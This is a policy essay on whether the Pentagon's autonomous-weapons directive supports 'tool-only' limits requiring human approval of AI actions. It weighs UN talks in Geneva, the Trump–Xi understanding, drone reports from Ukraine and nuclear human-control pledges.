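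Parts of this argument appear in print. The Future of Life Institute claims that today's drones "already keep a human in the loop". *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an Arms Control Association fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, attributes a 2012 definition of "in the loop" to the Defense Department. The 2012 directive does not use the phrase, and a definition would not require anyone to keep a person in the loop anyway.

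### What is left of the premise about US policy

Both forms of the premise about US policy are false. Under the directive, senior officials may approve weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and a commander can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" without approving individual strikes.

The United States does accept the weaker premise that autonomy in lethal force needs special testing and approval, though even this may slightly overstate its position. Horowitz describes the senior review as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". If he is right, programmes must produce mostly ordinary evidence, and the special part is that senior officials have to review it twice. Some autonomous weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for the others. Still, the department would not have needed to single out autonomy for this treatment if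 it regarded autonomous weapons as no different from other weapons.

Horowitz, one of the people who has tried hardest to correct the misreading, also regards the directive as an international precedent. He calls it a "role model" for countries working out their own policies on autonomy in weapons, but he wants them to copy its way of approving autonomous weapons.

### Licences, tiers and new approvals

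A civilian tool-only limit might apply to insulin pumps. In one kind of pump, software recommends a dose and a nurse decides whether to give it. In another, the software adjusts the dose by itself all night. The limit would forbid the second kind, because a wrong dose can kill.

Rules modelled on the directive would treat the two pumps differently without forbidding either. Both would need testing, and the self-adjusting pump would also need senior approval before development and again before patients used it. A narrow protective function, such as cutting off the insulin when a patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low, might be exempt from the senior approval, much as supervised guns that shoot down missiles are. A pump approved for adults would need a new approval if its maker retrained it for small children.

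The case for new approvals is stronger for AI than for most machines. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, published by Homeland Security News Wire, Ayeza Areej of the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad argues that certification shows only that a system met certain requirements at one time and under certain conditions. That is less reassuring for a system that keeps learning in use, especially if an enemy can feed it misleading data.

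Areej's argument also shows a gap in the directive. The Pentagon compares a modified weapon with the version officials approved, which works if engineers release updates one at a time. If a system adjusts itself every day, it is unclear when to resubmit it. Officials would have to decide in advance how much it may change and have someone monitor it, which is close to what she recommends.

The directive is a weaker precedent for licensing by an outside regulator, because the officials who review a weapon work for the department that wants to buy it. A pump maker could cite the directive to argue that its own executives should review and approve its products.

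The directive does not support a ban on autonomous action, and opponents of such a ban could cite it. The Pentagon considered machines that kill without a person's approval and chose to allow them under certain conditions. If senior officials may approve a drone that selects people as targets, a hospital could reasonably ask why nobody may approve a pump that sets its own doses.

### Geneva in September and November 2026

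Other states might accept a tool-only limit whatever the Pentagon does. The best place to check is the UN talks in Geneva, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states and protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. After more than a decade of discussion, it still has no protocol on autonomous weapons. Members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement (*Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, Associated Press, via WFTV).

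In early September, delegates at a meeting in Geneva tried to settle a document that could lead to international rules. On the last day, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that three diplomats thought American and Russian opposition had put agreement in doubt. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), government experts did reach consensus on the elements of a possible instrument before the November conference, but left open whether it would be legally binding.

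The November meeting was the convention's five-yearly review conference. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end, which no other state supported, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The United States, Russia and Israel had signalled that they would oppose binding rules. The United States instead proposed non-binding guidelines, with five years to write them.

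In the early hours of 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. But the UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

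Most states wanted more. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states called for negotiations, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. Mother Jones reports that nearly 100 countries pushed for the quick adoption of binding rules, and NPR counted at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating them. The figures differ partly because voting for talks commits a government to less than demanding a deadline does. France and Germany, which both have large arms industries, were among the 50, so support does not come only from countries with little to give up.

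The premise about other states is therefore partly true, since most states seem willing to accept some binding limit on autonomous weapons. But the argument depends on the claim that even the governments with the most to gain from these weapons have given them up, and the United States, Russia and Israel have not.

The rules campaigners propose also stop short of a tool-only limit. The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest, and Stop Killer Robots has a similar position. A ship's gun that selects incoming missiles by itself could probably stay in service under either proposal, while a tool-only limit would require a person to approve each shot. A government could therefore sign the treaty the Red Cross wants and still reject a tool-only limit.

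Some governments endorse human control in general while opposing rules that would define it. In December 2024 Russia told the UN that it regarded human control over weapons with AI as "an important constraint". In the same document it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and several similar terms into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The United States also rejects the phrase "meaningful human control".

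### What Trump and Xi agreed

The strongest recent evidence for the premise about other states comes from President Trump's meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for superintelligence, is the administration's name for AI.) He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If the two countries adopted this as a rule, it would come close to establishing the premise, at least for the largest decisions in war.

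The understanding is oral, and so far only one side has described it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes it. The Chinese state news agency quoted only a general remark by Xi about keeping AI "under human control". Bessent did not define "major military actions". Starting a war presumably counts, but a single drone attacking a single truck probably does not. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must keep, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

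On the day Trump and Xi met, the review conference was in its fourth day, and the United States opposed binding rules there. It was willing to state the principle but not to be bound to it by treaty. The understanding still helps advocates, who can now quote a member of Trump's cabinet instead of a directive that does not support them.

### The reports from Ukraine

Ukraine is a hard test for the premise that other states accept tool-only limits, because its army has more reason than most to use weapons that don't need a radio link. On 10 June 2026 New Scientist reported that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. Its source was Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who described a test about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

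Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model searched for people, buildings and vehicles and attacked them. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026) reports that the unit had no contact with the drones after launch. Piloted drones sent later to inspect the area found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

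If this account is accurate, the drones worked like the imaginary drone in its third setting, but with people among their targets. The evidence is thin. Nobody has footage of the attacks, and the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about the test. Kokhanovskyy was not there, and he is not a neutral witness because he runs a company that supplied the technology.

A second report concerns a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Areej writes that it had an Nvidia chip and cameras but apparently no antenna, and that Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded it had guided itself. As with the V2U drones found without a modem, the missing antenna does not show that software chose the target.

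Broader assessments still find little full autonomy at the front. The Associated Press, citing activists, reports that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few cases but not on a wide scale. Experts cited by the German news agency DPA in November saw no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use. Neither account rules out a single secret test, so the June report is possible but unconfirmed.

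Ukraine may have a rule closer to a tool-only limit than anything in the US directive. People at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said that the government forbids the use of AI in the final stage of an attack, according to HuffPost Greece. The rule cannot forbid all AI in that stage, because software steers many drones in the war for the last 500 metres, and The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that a Ukrainian guidance module costing $50 to $100 is in mass production. The rule presumably means that a person must decide to attack. Kokhanovskyy said officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax it.

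Advocates could fairly cite this as an example of a country that requires a human decision while fighting for its survival. The example is weaker because the government has not published the rule and the country apparently tested a weapon that broke it.

### The nuclear pledge

A version of the premise about US policy is true for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. The Providence essay calls this the only mention of a human in the loop in the Pentagon's strategy and policy.

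The pledge is still US policy. According to the Arms Control Association's fact sheet, the Trump administration repeated it in May 2026, in a report for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The administration now promises a human in the loop "for informing and executing" the president's decisions, and omits the earlier reference to "all actions critical to" them. The change may simply shorten the pledge, or it may leave a little more room for argument about which steps need a person.

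The 2022 document has no formal successor. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to conduct a less formal "nuclear strategy review" instead of a new posture review, according to Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Congress has endorsed the idea but has not made the pledge binding. In Section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, it said that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. But AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the section under the title "Sense of Congress", the usual label for a statement of opinion.

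Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have made some statement of this kind. The table gives the main statement by each of the seven, as the fact sheet reports it.

| State | Year | What it has said about nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2026 | It will keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | It will maintain "human political control" at all times |
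| France | 2022 | With Britain and the United States, it will keep human control and involvement in all critical actions |
| China | 2024 | With the United States, it affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them |
| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" |
| India | 2026 | Decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | After 2024 | It supports meaningful human control over their use and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

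These statements are the best evidence that states will accept a tool-only limit. They let software inform a decision but require a person to make it. AI already does much to inform decisions. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps to analyse large amounts of data. Daryl Kimball quotes him in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball worries that faster analysis could leave people less time to oversee the decision, and a pledge about who takes the final step would not prevent that.

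The nuclear powers also have not agreed on what "human control" means and are not discussing how to enforce it. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call the progress "modest" but describe China's 2024 commitment as a valuable first step.

Nuclear weapons are an unusually easy case for a tool-only limit. Launch decisions are rare and centralised, a mistake could destroy the country that made it, and no president is likely to want software to decide. Drones differ on every count, since an army may launch thousands of them in a week, often where the enemy is jamming the radio links to their operators. The nuclear pledge therefore supports tool-only limits on a few decisions with catastrophic consequences, which might include shutting down a national power grid, but it gives much less support to a limit on AI in general.

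Even a US Senate bill written to limit military AI draws a similar line. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would keep nuclear launch decisions with the president alone. Her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) explains that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises what appears to be the same bill. The bill would prohibit using AI to launch a nuclear weapon, but for autonomous weapons it would set a standard, forbidding them to use lethal force "without appropriate human judgment and supervision".

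### From war to everything else

The remaining premise, that a limit accepted in war will be accepted elsewhere, would be doubtful even if the directive were a ban. Armies have strong reasons to let machines act alone, because missiles are fast and radio links fail. But the case for a human decision is also strongest in war, because the decision is whether to kill someone. A government could forbid machines to kill without a human decision and see no reason to forbid them to do other things on their own. For example, anti-lock brakes have worked for decades without the driver's approval of each pulse, and few drivers want to give it.

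The Trump administration, for example, has repeated the nuclear pledge, and by Bessent's account it accepts that AI should not act alone in major military actions. Yet Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, VOA reports. His government accepts limits on a few military decisions but does not accept that those limits should be extended.

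The Pentagon objects to a strict limit mostly for military reasons, such as jamming and missiles that arrive too fast for a person to respond. Those reasons would not apply to software that decides who gets a loan or how long someone stays in prison. So the directive's failure as a precedent is not evidence that governments would reject requiring a human decision in those cases, though advocates of tool-only limits would have to argue for each one on its merits.

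### Better arguments for the precedent

Although the directive is not a ban, one can argue that practice has been more cautious than it requires. US forces have no publicly known AI weapon that picks its own targets. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that Ukraine had not used his "Terminator" drones more widely after the test. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions, according to InternetUA.

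Militaries have also gained much of the benefit of autonomy while people still select the targets. A CSIS study described by The Decoder found that software guidance in the last stretch of a flight raised the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. If a person picks the target and the software only steers, the drone fits a tool-only limit. An army that can get most of the gain this way may not feel much pressure to let software choose targets.

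This is a good argument about what armies do now, but an army can hold back without accepting a limit. It may keep a person in charge because its software still confuses friends with enemies, and stop doing so when the software improves. Human approval can also be cursory. According to OKO.press, Israeli officers often had only seconds to accept or reject targets that software proposed in Gaza, although a person formally made each decision.

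Another reply is that norms can grow from rules that people have described wrongly. If generals and presidents keep saying that a human always decides, the public may come to expect it, and a government that does otherwise will have to explain why. Something similar has happened with nuclear weapons, though no treaty required it. Three Western governments committed to human control in 2022, China joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2024, and Russia and India made statements in 2026.

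But the nuclear statements accurately described what each government was promising. With autonomous weapons, the United States has repeatedly told other governments in Geneva that it does not accept such a rule. International lawyers look for consistent practice and a belief that the law requires it before they recognise an unwritten rule, and a state's open denial of the obligation makes that belief harder to show. An official's mistaken remark to a journalist is unlikely to outweigh years of formal objections. The norm could still grow as a political expectation, particularly if Washington and Beijing put their Shenzhen understanding in writing.

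The most practical reply is that review is a first step. A government that already tests and approves autonomous systems has people who know how to do it, and it can raise the standard later. Congress has moved a little in this direction by requiring the Pentagon to report waivers of the senior review.

Horowitz sees review as a way to get good autonomous weapons into service, arguing that it will increase troops' trust in them and make their use more effective. The Pentagon can also loosen the rules, as it did in 2023 when it added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and Trump has ordered a rewrite meant to support the adoption of AI. Both advocates of strict limits and people who want them relaxed can press their case through a licensing system.

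### How the misreading hurts advocates

Repeating the misreading most hurts people who want a tool-only limit, because it makes new rules seem unnecessary. A senator who believes the Pentagon already requires a person to approve every strike has little reason to put that requirement into law, and a diplomat who believes it has little reason to insist on a treaty. The misreading also makes weak offers look strong, such as the Pentagon's offer to acknowledge its existing policies in a contract with Anthropic.

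Advocates are still asking for rules that many people think already exist. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include limits in the next defence bill. The House version would create a programme for reporting AI incidents across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. This would help officials learn from an autonomous weapon's mistakes, but it would not require a person to approve the attack.

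The misreading also puts an advocate's credibility at risk, because the directive is public and an opponent can read out the section on senior review. The audience may then be slower to believe the advocate about the nuclear pledge, which is real. It would be safer to say that the United States keeps a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, requires senior approval for some autonomous weapons, and opposes a binding treaty on them. This is less reassuring, but it gives legislators a reason to act.
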